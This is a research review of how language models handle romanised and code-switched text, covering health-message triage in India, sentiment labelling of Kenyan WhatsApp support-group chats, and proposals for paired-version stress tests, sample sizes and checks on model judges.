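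The top five models also agreed with each other less often on romanised messages. All five gave the same label to 52.2% of these, compared with 60.4% of native-script messages. The two groups contained different messages, so some of the romanised ones may simply have been more ambiguous.

### Newer models

Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year behind the strongest models of late 2026. Few studies have tested newer models on similar text, and each leaves out something that *Script Gap* includes.

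*Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in content. It used 4,161 questions that women in informal settlements in Mumbai asked a prototype chatbot by text or voice. The questions were mostly in romanised Hindi with varying amounts of English. One question was "Det ke pahele piryat q aata hai" ("why do periods come before the date"), where "det" is "date" and "piryat" is "period". Models had to assign each question to one of eight topics and one of 40 subtopics.

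GPT-5 showed no clear improvement over the older GPT-4o on this task. It scored 78.4 on a version of F1 that gives partial credit for the right topic, and GPT-4o scored 77.9, a difference well within the margin of error. It got both the topic and the subtopic right for 68.3% of questions.

The script may not have caused GPT-5's errors. Dey and colleagues have no native-script or English version of the questions for comparison, and they didn't give the models the detailed definitions that the annotators used. GPT-5 misclassified a question about whether the Muslim community accepts family planning, which the annotators had put under family planning rather than cultural or religious norms. A person without the definitions might well make the same mistake. GPT-5 did recognise "Safaiya kaise karwate hain?", a question about abortion that uses "cleaning" as a euphemism, while Llama 3.3 70B did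 not.

*5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) does compare scripts. It contains online posts and comments in five regional dialects of Bengali, each with a romanised version. The dataset excludes heavily mixed items, so code-switching can't explain the results. Without examples, Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.4 BLEU when translating into English from native script and 40.1 from romanised text. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 38.0 to 24.6. When classifying posts as subjective or objective, the two models lost only 2.6 and 2.2 points of F1, respectively.

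Translation accuracy probably drops more than classification accuracy because a translation has to account for every word, while a message can often be classified from its general meaning. Emergency triage is a classification task, but a single word can change the correct label.

Other results in the paper look unreliable. Subjectivity F1 fell by exactly 2.0 points for all seven models when they received examples, and BLEU fell by exactly 12.0 for all four models after fine-tuning. Real measurements almost never change by identical amounts across models. The scores without examples don't show this pattern, but they come from the same study and need to be replicated.

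The evidence on the strongest models is better for writing romanised text than for reading it. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 142 English questions and answers in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Two of GPT-5.5's 426 outputs were invalid (for example, empty or partly in native script), compared with nine of Claude Opus 4.8's and 54 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Both of GPT-5.5's invalid outputs were for Kannada, and Claude had none for Hindi.

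A model that writes good romanised Kannada was presumably trained on a fair amount of it, but it may still have trouble reading messages whose spellings differ from its own. Claude Opus 4.6 still lost five to eight points on the mixed and romanised tasks described earlier, so the problem may remain.

### Converting and routing messages

The simplest remedy is to convert each message to native script before labelling it, and GPT-4o's conversions worked well. But the converter has to use context. When Jawad and colleagues converted their romanised Bengali back to native script with fixed rules, Gemini 3 Flash's translation score (chrF++, which measures matching character sequences) fell from 57.8 to 55.6. Its score on the original native script was 62.1.

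The result doesn't establish their conclusion that romanisation destroys information that can't be recovered. Several Bengali sounds share one Latin spelling, so a rule applied to one word at a time will often produce the wrong word, but a reader who knows that the sentence is about fever can usually tell which word fits. Gemini did better with the romanised text than with the faulty conversion, which suggests that it was already resolving some of the ambiguity.

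This step may not need a large model. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) describes a converter with only 60 million parameters, trained on 2.7 million pairs of romanised and native-script text. A service would need to test the converter on its own messages first, because using one that changes one symptom into another is worse than not using a converter at all.

Khullar and colleagues propose a different remedy, uncertainty-based selective routing. The model first labels every message using the ordinary prompt, then labels those with uncertain labels again using a second prompt that accounts for the script. The table compares this method with using either prompt for every message, with results averaged equally across the six languages.

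| Method, romanised messages | GPT-4o, weighted F1 | GPT-4o, emergencies found | Qwen3-80B, weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergencies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 73.8 | 62.5% | 66.9 | 63.9% |
| Script-aware prompt for all | 76.7 | 50.8% | 76.5 | 65.3% |
| Script-aware prompt when uncertain | 81.4 | 68.7% | 74.6 | 73.2% |

The middle row shows why F1 alone is a poor guide. Using the script-aware prompt for every message raised GPT-4o's F1 by three points, but the model then found only about half of the emergencies. Routing avoided this, presumably because it kept the labels that the model had assigned with high confidence, which were mostly correct. Routing sent 24% of GPT-4o's messages and 16% of Qwen3's to the second prompt, so it was also cheaper than using that prompt for every message.

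Routing helped with both native-script and romanised messages. It cut GPT-4o's gap between scripts from 5.8 points to 1.2, but left Qwen3 with a gap of about seven points. GPT-4o still missed nearly a third of emergencies in romanised messages.

A service can also avoid relying on a single label from a model. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp system for India that checks each message for danger signs before a language model writes anything. Fixed rules catch explicit phrases such as "severe bleeding", and a second component matches indirect or colloquial descriptions by meaning. High-risk messages get a reply that experts wrote in advance, and the language model can still escalate any of the others.

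On 150 labelled test items, this first check caught 86.7% of emergencies. This figure isn't comparable with those in *Script Gap*, because the items and labels differ and Jha and colleagues don't break it down by script. Fixed rules are the component most likely to miss an unusual spelling, so detecting emergencies in romanised messages has to depend mostly on the matching by meaning.

### The estimate of 2 million extra errors

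Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at their partner organisation alone. The calculation is

41 million patients × 56% romanised × 8.5% extra errors ≈ 1.95 million

The 8.5% is an average gap in F1 rather than in error rate, but using error rates doesn't change the estimate much. According to the counts of right and wrong labels in an appendix, GPT-4o mislabelled 25.7% of native-script messages and 32.4% of romanised ones, while Claude mislabelled 20.9% and 28.9%. Those differences would give about 1.5 million extra errors for GPT-4o and 1.8 million for Claude. The reported range of 5 to 12 points would give 1.1 million to 2.8 million.

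The bigger weakness is that the 41 million figure counts the patients the organisation reaches, not the messages it receives. The calculation assumes that each patient sends exactly one message and that a model labels it with no conversion, routing or human check. Many patients may never write, and others may write every week. The calculation also attributes the whole difference between the two groups of messages to the script. Most of the extra errors would probably be routine questions labelled "insufficient information", so the total is a poor guide to how many emergencies the service would miss.

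## Sentiment in Kenyan WhatsApp groups

Two studies had models label the sentiment of messages from Nairobi as positive, negative or neutral. The messages were in Swahili, English and Sheng, an urban slang that young Kenyans build from Swahili, English and local languages. Slang, irregular spelling and knowledge shared within a group can make such chats hard to interpret. Swahili and English both use the Latin alphabet, so script can't explain a model's errors on chats that mix them, although it could explain errors on the health questions from India.

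### The messages and their first labels

The messages come from two WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV, one for ages 14 to 17 and the other for ages 18 to 24. A health worker ran both groups as part of a research project. The members had agreed to let researchers study the chats, but they wrote to get advice and support each other, so the text is essentially natural. Because the messages are so personal, researchers share them only on request, which makes it less likely that they are in models' training data.

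*A Linguistic Annotation Framework to Study Interactions in Multilingual Healthcare Conversational Forums* (Mondal, Bali and colleagues, 2021) describes how annotators labelled all 6,556 messages. The average message had about five words. Roughly 24% mixed languages and 19% contained a spelling mistake. Some messages switch languages within a word, as in "Mimi nilichukua my siz tukalost" ("I took my sister and I got lost"), where "tukalost" adds Swahili verb prefixes to the English "lost".

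Two Kenyan annotators labelled each message after seeing up to ten earlier ones. They used "positive" only for strongly positive opinions and counted greetings as neutral, so about nine messages in ten were neutral. In a pilot on 395 messages, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.92 for negative sentiment but only 0.67 for positive.

### What a high score concealed

*Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) used these labels to test seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The test kept only the 3,719 messages with at least three words. Each model received one message at a time, with definitions of the three labels, and had to justify the label it chose. One aim was to flag negative messages for the health worker.

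Mistral 7B had the highest weighted F1, just ahead of GPT-4, and Llama 2 70B had the lowest. But 3,501 of the messages were neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would get a weighted F1 of about 91 without finding any of the 137 negative messages. Mistral did best on neutral messages, while the two versions of GPT-4 did best on negative ones, the ones that mattered more to the health worker. The paper shows every model's answers for four negative messages, and Mistral labelled all four neutral.

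The models' explanations showed that a model could misread a message and still label it correctly. One member wrote "Mm nimeboeka acha ni lale gud 9t", which means "I'm bored, let me sleep, good night". Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the makers of Mistral 7B, translated this as "I have given up, it's late now, 9 o'clock". It then labelled the message negative, which counts as correct.

GPT-4 correctly translated "Kama hauko shule shindaapo" as "If you are not in school, stay there", but labelled it neutral. The annotators had labelled it negative because it dismisses people who aren't in school as having nothing to contribute. Llama 2 70B also labelled it negative, but only because it misread the message as sadness that the school was closed.

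One of the researchers, who speaks all three languages, analysed the explanations for 261 messages, and three other native speakers reviewed 15 of these. They found that the GPT-4 models usually translated correctly, while the other models often mistranslated Swahili and Sheng and relied on any English in the message. The paper gives no count of these errors, so it shows that a model can misread a message and still label it correctly, but not how often this happens.

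The comparison with the annotators was also somewhat unfair to the models, which received each message alone. If "stay there" was a reply to another member's message, the annotators could read that earlier message, but GPT-4 didn't receive it.

### New labels and newer models

In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) removed this mismatch by having two Kenyans aged 20 to 24 label each message in isolation. The annotators first labelled 100 messages together, then worked separately and met regularly to discuss difficult cases. They agreed on 6,121 messages (1,196 positive, 351 negative and 4,574 neutral) and disagreed on 76.

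The researchers tested GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4-32k and five open models, giving each definitions and worked examples. On the messages with agreed labels, the average F1 over the three labels ranged from 77 for Llama 3 8B to 90 for GPT-4-32k and Mistral 7B.

However, the scores for individual labels are inconsistent with one another. GPT-4-Turbo's F1 was 98 for positive, 92 for negative and 75 for neutral. Any error on a neutral message also counts as an error for one of the other two labels. The positive and negative scores allow only about 110 errors, but a neutral score of 75 requires at least 1,800. The scores for five of the other six models have the same problem.

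The researchers may have scored each label using only the messages that belonged to it. In that case, GPT-4-Turbo labelled about 40% of neutral messages as positive or negative, and its high scores on those two labels don't reflect these errors. A health worker would need to know how many of them to expect before using such a system.

### What flipping the sentiment tests

A model can label a message correctly for a poor reason. It might label any message that mentions illness as negative, or default to "positive" when its confidence is low. To detect such shortcuts, Ochieng and colleagues created a second version of each message with the opposite sentiment. For example, "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") becomes "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea").

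A model that relies on the topic will give the original and flipped versions of a message the same label and get one wrong. A model that always answers "positive" would be right on 77% of the original positive and negative messages but only 23% of the flipped ones. The test therefore checks whether a model responds to the words that carry the sentiment, which a single label can't show.

GPT-4 wrote three flipped versions of each of the 1,547 positive and negative messages and chose the best one. The table gives each model's average F1 for the positive and negative messages it answered, and the share it answered.

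| Model | F1, original | Answered, original | F1, flipped | Answered, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96 | 100% | 98 | 100% |
| GPT-4-32k | 97 | 100% | 98 | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 94 | 100% | 79 | 99.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94 | 100% | 98 | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 93 | 95.9% | 98 | 47.6% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 91 | 100% | 93 | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87 | 90.2% | 93 | 37.6% |

Ochieng and colleagues multiply F1 by the share of messages answered and call the result effective F1. Gemma's effective F1 falls from 94 to 47. They describe drops like this as brittleness, caused by both wrong labels and missing answers. The table supports that description only for Phi-4, whose labels became less accurate. Its F1 on messages flipped to positive was 67, although its average reported confidence was the highest of any model (4.71 out of 5).

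The other four open models lost points only because they returned no valid label for more than half of the flipped messages. Their F1 on the messages they did label was higher than on the originals, although those messages may have been easier. Gemma, Mistral and OpenChat come from different developers, yet all three labelled between 47.4% and 47.6% of the flipped messages. These shares would probably have differed more if the messages had confused the models. A technical fault, such as a batch of requests that failed for all three, seems at least as likely. Rerunning the unanswered messages would settle which explanation is right.

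### How good the flipped messages were

Six people rated a sample of 50 flipped messages on four yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4 models answered the same questions.

| Share of flipped messages rated as | People | GPT-4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 89% | 100% |
| Natural | 68% | 97% |
| Clearly reversed in sentiment | 79% | 98% |
| Otherwise unchanged in meaning | 78% | 58% |

People found the sentiment clearly reversed in only 79% of cases, but the two GPT-4 models scored 98 on the full set. GPT-4 had written the messages and selected the versions to use as most effective, so the score may partly reflect its agreement with the intended sentiment. Labels on generated text generally need checking. In *Synthetic Data Generation Pipeline for Low-Resource Swahili Sentiment Analysis*, by Gyamfi, Kondoro and colleagues, a native speaker agreed with 81% of the labels on the generated Swahili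 text.

Flipping a message's sentiment also changed its language and tone. One member wrote "I will check on that coz nakohoa sana adi naumwa na kifua" ("...because I'm coughing so much that my chest hurts"). GPT-4 kept the opening words but replaced the rest with an English statement that the writer felt much better and no longer had a cough or a sore chest. This removed the Swahili, so the two versions aren't a matched control for sentiment, and a model with weak Swahili would find the second easier. GPT-4 also expanded shorthand and rewrote informal Swahili in its standard form. The messages it made negative were often much harsher than what the members would have written.

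GPT-4 also misunderstood some mixed words. "But kulinice" means "but it was nice", with English "nice" attached to a Swahili verb form. GPT-4 reversed the meaning to "but kulinice was disappointing", apparently treating "kulinice" as the name of something.

A better version of this test would have community members write the flipped messages and keep the same mix of languages. It would also report how often a model labelled both versions of a message correctly, since separate averages don't show this.

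### How much of the error is disagreement

Annotators can understand a message and still disagree about its sentiment. One group member wrote "uyu sasa anachoma manzee" ("this guy is now messing up, bro") with laughing emojis. One annotator labelled it negative because it ridicules someone, while the other labelled it positive because the writer seemed amused. They also disagreed about "Nmeacha izea" ("I'm sorry, I have stopped"), which one considered a casual, neutral apology and the other a positive sign of remorse.

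Disputes like these affected only 1.2% of messages, and the main scores exclude them, so they appear to explain very little of the models' error. But the two annotators were close in age, had trained together and discussed hard cases as they worked, so they probably agreed more often than two random members of the groups would.

A comparison with the first set of labels suggests much more room for disagreement. Mondal and colleagues report percentages that imply at most about 450 positive messages, but the new annotators agreed on 1,196 in a slightly smaller version of the same dataset. At least 740 or so messages, about 12% of the total, must therefore have become positive when the researchers changed the annotators and the rules. The new rules counted expressions of joy, support, pride or optimism as positive, not just strong opinions. A model that understood every message and followed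 the old rules perfectly would still lose many points under the new ones.

Most of this uncertainty is about whether a message is neutral. In four of the five disputed messages printed in the paper, one annotator chose neutral and the other chose positive or negative. Models probably also differ mostly in which messages they label neutral. GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral 7B agreed only moderately on the undisputed messages (kappa of 0.48). Ochieng and colleagues interpret this as a difference in "worldview", but a simpler explanation is that Mistral labels more messages neutral.

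So a large share of the apparent errors on neutral messages could be disagreement about the labeling rules. This is less likely when a model confuses positive with negative, although teasing can make that distinction uncertain too.

### Mistranslations are errors whatever the label

Gemma 7B, one of the models in the 2024 study, translated "Me siyo beste yako" ("I'm not your friend") as "I am your best friend". Disagreement about labels can't excuse this error, because the translation reverses the meaning.

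Ochieng and colleagues also evaluated the models' explanations. Two annotators rated 480 explanations for faithfulness to the message, cultural appropriateness, logic and clarity. On messages with agreed labels, the faithfulness score was 98% for GPT-4-Turbo and 97% for Gemma 3 27B, but only 62% for Mistral 7B, which had tied for the highest F1. There were only about 30 explanations per model, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

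Explanations can also be rated when the label is disputed, and GPT-4-Turbo's explanations of the disputed messages got full marks on all four criteria. The two annotators labelled "uyu sasa anachoma manzee" differently, and a model can explain the message well while choosing either label.

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its label, so a mistranslation in the explanation doesn't prove that the same mistake produced the label. The mistranslation is still a serious fault if a health worker reads the explanation to decide whether someone needs help. Using GPT-4 to rate explanations would miss some of these faults, because it gave higher ratings than the human annotators did, especially to the weaker models.

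### Slang, culture, context and switching

Neither study shows how much each feature of the chats contributes to the errors, because a single message often contains several features. One member wrote "tuache iyo story ju ishaanza kuniboo" ("let's leave that story, it's starting to bore me"). "Kuniboo" is Sheng slang, but it also seems to be English "bore" inside a Swahili verb. The slang, the switch within the word or both could have led Gemma 7B to interpret the message as an accusation of lying.

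Some errors occur without code-switching. All seven models in the 2024 study wrongly labelled an English chain message beginning "Send to everyone you love" as positive, apparently because it kept mentioning love. The annotators treated it as a neutral instruction to forward something. GPT-4's error on the message about school wasn't a translation error either, so it must have come from missing context or cultural knowledge, or from a different idea of what counts as negative.

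Sentiment and language are also linked in this dataset. Of the 137 negative messages used in 2024, 109 contained some Swahili, Sheng or a mixed word, while 64 of the 80 positive ones were in English apart from names and similar items. A model that is weak in Swahili would therefore do badly on negative messages even if it had no particular difficulty with negative sentiment. Only two of the 3,719 messages were entirely in Sheng, too few to measure the effect of slang by itself.

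The dataset offers a way to separate some of these causes, since every message has an English translation by a native speaker. If a model labelled the translation correctly but not the original, the language would be the likely cause. If it failed on both, researchers could test whether adding the ten earlier messages helped. The translations would need checking first. Mondal and colleagues found that "Poa sana" ("very good") had been mistranslated as "Hey", which changed how an annotator classified the message.

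### Current models

Both studies used models that are far behind the best of late 2026. Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2026) kept the same models and results in the conference version of *Reasoning Beyond Labels* but limited their main criticism to the "smaller open-weight models in our study".

Newer models do very well in standard Swahili. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 121 models on the language knowledge children need to learn to read, and GPT-5.4 scored 97.8% in Swahili. Weak Swahili is therefore less likely to cause errors in the strongest models than it was in Mistral 7B. But a test of early literacy is weak evidence of whether a model understands "kuniboo" or recognises a dismissive remark about school, and Sheng keeps changing.

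RideKE, a public dataset described in *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024), could provide a partial test. It has more than 29,000 Twitter posts in Kenyan English, Swahili and Sheng about ride-hailing, with 2,000 human-labelled posts for testing. Running current models on these would show how well they handle the slang. It would show less about how they handle close-knit groups, where the meaning of a message can depend on who wrote it and what someone else has just said.

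## What a realistic stress test would need to include

Most of the tests described so far use either natural text or controlled comparisons. A realistic stress test would need both, because natural text shows how often a model fails and matched controls help to explain why. The study of Indian health messages came closest, since its researchers tested real romanised messages both as written and after converting them to native script. The same approach could cover spelling and language choice, using messages from many more communities.

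### Which messages to collect

The messages should come from several regions and platforms, since people who share a language pair don't all mix it the same way. Sheth and colleagues report that performance drops by 25–35% when a model is tested on the same pair from another region, as with Mandarin–English from Hong Kong and Singapore. They attribute this figure to Doğruöz, Sitaram and Yong's review of datasets, which contains no such experiment, so the size of the effect is unclear. A test with messages labelled by the writer's region could measure it.

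Within each region and platform, researchers should draw messages at random instead of searching for mixed-language phrases. The sample should keep single-language, very short and badly misspelt messages. Researchers should score mixed-language and single-language text separately.

Recent messages are better than old ones because slang changes and old public posts may be in a model's training data. Researchers can rule out memorisation by collecting messages written after the model's training data ends.

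Many of the test messages should contain no English. According to Sheth and colleagues, 92% of code-switched social-media datasets involve English. When someone mixes Kazakh with Russian, or Guaraní with Spanish, a model has no English words to help it interpret the message. Tests built almost entirely on English pairs may therefore overstate how well models work for these users.

A realistic test would also need messages that mix three languages. About 7% of people in India are trilingual, but Sheth and colleagues found only isolated datasets that mix three languages. To show whether a third language adds difficulty, the test would need two-language versions of the same messages. For example, a message in Gujarati, Hindi and English could also appear with its English words translated into Hindi. The *PingPong* chats lacked such versions.

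Finally, the test should keep whole threads, including the links between each reply and the message it answers. Models should label each message twice, once alone and once with the thread, to measure how much they gain from context. Annotators and models should have the same context, unlike in the first Kenyan study, where only the annotators could read earlier messages.

The test should also measure safety behaviour on code-switched text, since a model that behaves safely in English may not do so in every language mix.

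### Who should label them

The annotators should belong to the communities that wrote the messages. A Hindi speaker from another city may know every word of a message and still miss a joke or a local euphemism. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of multilingual studies that use models as judges, recommends that researchers document their human evaluators' language skills, expertise, and the population they represent. A description such as "three graduate-level annotators" doesn't show whether they would understand teenagers' group chats.

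Even well-chosen annotators will disagree. Sheth and colleagues list 40% disagreement between annotators for Bollywood NLI, a Hindi–English inference dataset, and link it to cultural ambiguity. Researchers often settle such cases by majority vote or remove them, but both methods hide that some messages have more than one reasonable reading.

A better method is to publish every annotator's label. Suppose three of five annotators call a message negative and two call it neutral. Under a majority vote, "neutral" and "positive" are both marked wrong. If the test gives credit in proportion to the votes, "neutral" scores 0.4 and "positive" scores 0, which better reflects how serious the two errors are. This scoring also gives credit for matching careless labels, so annotators should have a separate option for "I don't understand this message".

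To measure human accuracy, researchers should compare each annotator only with the other annotators, since a majority vote that includes the annotator's own label inflates the result, as in the satire study. People should also label the rewritten versions described below. If they too find the real messages harder than the rewrites, part of the models' drop in performance comes from messages that are unclear to anyone.

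### Giving each message in several versions

Each real message should appear in versions that change its spelling, script and languages while keeping its meaning. The table illustrates this with an invented message to an online shop and invented accuracy figures for a model that sorts such messages by topic.

| Version | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A. As typed | bhai parcel abhi tk nhi aya, refund kb milega | 70% |
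| B. Mixed, standard spelling | bhai parcel abhi tak nahi aaya, refund kab milega | 75% |
| C. Mixed, standard spelling, native script | भाई parcel अभी तक नहीं आया, refund कब मिलेगा | 79% |
| D. Hindi only, native script | भाई पार्सल अभी तक नहीं आया, पैसे वापस कब मिलेंगे | 82% |
| E. Hindi only, Latin letters, standard spelling | bhai parcel abhi tak nahi aaya, paise wapas kab milenge | 75% |
| F. Hindi only, Latin letters, writer's spelling | bhai parcel abhi tk nhi aya, paise wps kb milenge | 68% |
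| G. English only | Mate, the parcel still hasn't come. When will I get my refund? | 86% |

The model scores 12 points lower on version A, the message as typed, than on version D, in ordinary written Hindi. One way to divide this loss is to start with version A and change one feature at a time. Correcting the spelling (A to B) adds 5 points, converting the Hindi words to native script (B to C) adds 4, and replacing the English word "refund" with Hindi (C to D) adds 3. Measured this way, spelling causes the largest loss and code-switching the smallest.

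Changing the same features in a different order changes the estimated effect of each. Replacing the English first (A to F) lowers accuracy by 2 points, so code-switching now appears to help the model slightly. Correcting the spelling (F to E) then adds 7 points, and changing the script (E to D) adds another 7, so the total gain is still 12 points.

| Order of changes | Spelling | Script | Switching | Total |
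|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, script, switching | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Spelling, switching, script | 5 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Switching, spelling, script | 7 | 7 | −2 | 12 |
| Average | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 12 |

The split depends on the order because the features interact. A familiar English word such as "refund" helps the model when the Hindi is hard to read, so removing it makes performance worse. If the Hindi is clearly written, the model doesn't need that help, and the switch to English is a small obstacle. Something similar may have happened with the Indian health messages, where models did better on romanised messages that also contained English.

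If a single split is necessary, the average over the three orders is a fair summary. But readers who saw only an average of 0.3 for switching might think it hardly matters, when its effect in this example ranges from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 3. Publishing the score for every version would be better, because readers could then make the comparison they need.

The table leaves out orders in which the script changes before the spelling. Hindi vowels are written differently in the two scripts, so it isn't clear how to write "kb" in native script while keeping its irregular spelling. For the same reason, going straight from A to C mixes the effects of spelling and script, as GPT-4o's conversions of the health messages did.

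If the model can't sort the English version (G) correctly, the task itself is probably too hard for it, and the message is a poor test of code-switching. The English score is also the right comparison for judging whether people who write in English get better service. In this example they do, by 16 points.

Comparing these versions can also show whether it works best to correct the spelling of messages, convert them to native script or translate them before passing them to a model. Mazumder and Anil note that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether converting or translating mixed text works better. The best choice seems to depend on the task and script, but they found no study that tests this. Running a model on versions B, C, D and G of the same messages would test it.

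Making the versions is slow, but software could draft some of them. Mazumder and Anil cite a study of sentiment in Arabic typed with Latin letters, in which automatic conversion to Arabic script gave an F1 of 76 and manual conversion gave 78. That two-point difference is large relative to a spelling effect of five points, so people should still check the drafts.

The researchers also need fixed rules for spelling romanised Hindi and for deciding whether "parcel" counts as English or as a borrowed Hindi word (the table treats it as borrowed in the Hindi-only versions). Version F requires someone to guess how the writer would have spelt the new Hindi words, and the writer is the best person to do that.

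Annotators who haven't seen the originals should then label the rewritten versions. If their labels differ from those given to the originals, the rewriting may have changed the meaning, as happened with some of the sentiment-flipped messages in the Kenyan study.

### How many messages are enough

Using the same messages in every version greatly reduces the number needed. When comparing two versions, the informative messages are those where the model is right on one version and wrong on the other. The number of pairs needed is approximately

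n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² ÷ d²

Here D is the share of pairs in which the model is right on only one version, and d is the difference in accuracy that the researchers want to detect. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of size d, at 80%.

Suppose the model is right only on the standard version for 10% of messages and right only on the typed version for 5%. Then D is 0.15 and d is 0.05, and the formula gives

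n = (0.759 + 0.323)² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 470

So about 470 pairs are enough to detect a difference of five points. If the researchers instead compared two separate groups of messages, with accuracies of 80% and 75%, they would need about 1,090 messages in each group, and they couldn't be sure the groups were equally difficult.

The number of pairs needed is sensitive to both the share of pairs that disagree and the size of the difference to be detected. If 25% of pairs disagree instead of 15%, the test needs about 780 pairs. Detecting a three-point difference with 15% disagreement takes about 1,310 pairs. A pilot study of about 100 messages would give a rough estimate of the share that disagree.

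These numbers apply to each group that the researchers want to measure separately. A test with 470 messages spread across ten communities can detect an overall loss of five points, but it has only about 47 messages per community.

The formula also assumes that the messages are independent, which they aren't if the same person wrote many of them. A common correction multiplies the number needed by

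1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of messages per person and r measures how similar one person's results are. With ten messages per person and a modest similarity of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the test needs about 890 messages from 89 people instead of 470 from 470 people. The satire study had the same problem in a more extreme form, with 391 approved items that all came from 50 sentences. Collecting a few messages from many people is usually better than collecting many from a few.

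### What to report

The main result should be the paired difference in accuracy, with an interval. Suppose a model labels both versions of 470 messages and gets 48 right only in the standard version and 24 right only in the typed version. The difference is 24 ÷ 470, or 5.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.6. The loss is probably real, but the interval is too wide to show whether it is minor or serious, so a test may need more messages to measure a loss well than to detect one.

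Researchers should report label stability alongside accuracy. In this example, at least 72 of the 470 labels (15%) differ between the two versions. Some models also give different answers when run again on the same text. Running each typed message twice would show how much of the 15% is ordinary variation and how much comes from the spelling.

The report should also give results for the worst-served group, because an acceptable-looking average can hide a large loss. If nine communities lose two points each and the tenth loses 20, the average loss is only 3.8 points.

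However, the lowest score among many groups will be low partly by chance. If a model is 80% accurate for each of 20 communities, and the test includes 100 messages from each, the lowest score will typically be about 72% or 73%. To avoid mistaking chance for poor performance, researchers should define the groups in advance, report an uncertainty interval for each, and retest the lowest-scoring group on new messages.

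### Why model judges need checking

Tasks with fixed labels are easy to score, but open answers and summaries are harder, and many researchers use another model to judge them. Sheth and colleagues warn that model judges often rate performance higher than people do, especially in languages with few resources or non-Latin scripts.

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with more than 20,000 human judgments in eight languages. In *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025), most of the ten LLM judges tested agreed less with human judgments in Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu than in English, French and German.

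*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found a bias that would directly affect comparisons between matched versions. The study gave judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Scores on a five-point scale differed by up to about half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew got some of the highest scores, while French, Italian and English got some of the lowest.

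A bias of this size could hide a real drop in quality. If a model's replies deserve an average of 4.0 in English and 3.6 in Hindi, but the judge adds 0.4 to every Hindi score, both averages will be 4.0 and the model will seem equally good in both languages.

The usual check is whether a judge prefers the better of two replies in the same language, and many of the judges did so more than 90% of the time. This wouldn't reveal a bias toward one language, because a judge that adds 0.4 to the score of every Hindi reply still ranks the Hindi replies correctly. But when Zhou and colleagues applied one pass mark to all languages, the share of replies that passed differed by as much as 43 percentage points between languages.

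Their replies were each in a single language, so the direction and size of the bias on mixed replies are unknown. To measure them, a stress test would need people to rate a sample of replies in every language and version. Such human checks are still not routine. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages, and eight reported no check against human or reference labels. Others checked only some of their languages. One paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where the check was probably least needed.

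### Rewriting search queries by hand and by model

One way to collect test items is to combine a small set rewritten by people with a much larger set written by a model. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* to test retrieval systems, which search a collection for documents relevant to a query.

For the small set, CSR-L, three of the researchers rewrote 455 English queries from four existing tests, mixing in Chinese or Japanese. One person rewrote each query, and another checked it and could edit or discard it. The documents stayed in English.

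The table gives results for Chinese–English queries on two of the tests, Touché 2020 (arguments on public debates) and TREC-COVID (research on COVID-19). The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. BM25 is an older method that matches words, e5-large-v2 is a model built mainly for English, and the other two models are multilingual.

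| System | Touché, English | Touché, mixed | TREC-COVID, English | TREC-COVID, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| e5-large-v2 | 42.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 50.4 |
| Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 | 65.3 | 48.5 | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.8 | 68.6 | 94.7 | 89.7 |

Every system lost accuracy on both tests, and the strongest lost 7.2 and 5.0 points. The tests have only 49 and 50 queries, so these figures are rough estimates. Losses were smaller in code search, where a query contains a lot of other information.

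In an additional experiment, Zeng and colleagues added common Chinese words to the vocabulary of e5-large-v2 and gave each one a starting representation based on its English translations. This recovered about two-thirds of the model's average loss on Chinese–English queries, and the same method recovered about two-fifths on Japanese–English ones. Missing vocabulary therefore seems to explain much of the loss in an English-centred model, but probably less of it in a multilingual one.

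The larger set, CS-MTEB, covers 11 tasks and mixes English with nine other languages. A language model produced the mixed text from a prompt based on the human-written queries, and the researchers checked 50 of the results by hand. The largest drop they highlight is 27%, for e5-large-v2 on Chinese–English text, where its average score fell from 55.9 to 40.7. The scores of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small multilingual model, dropped 10% to 11% in the four main language pairs.

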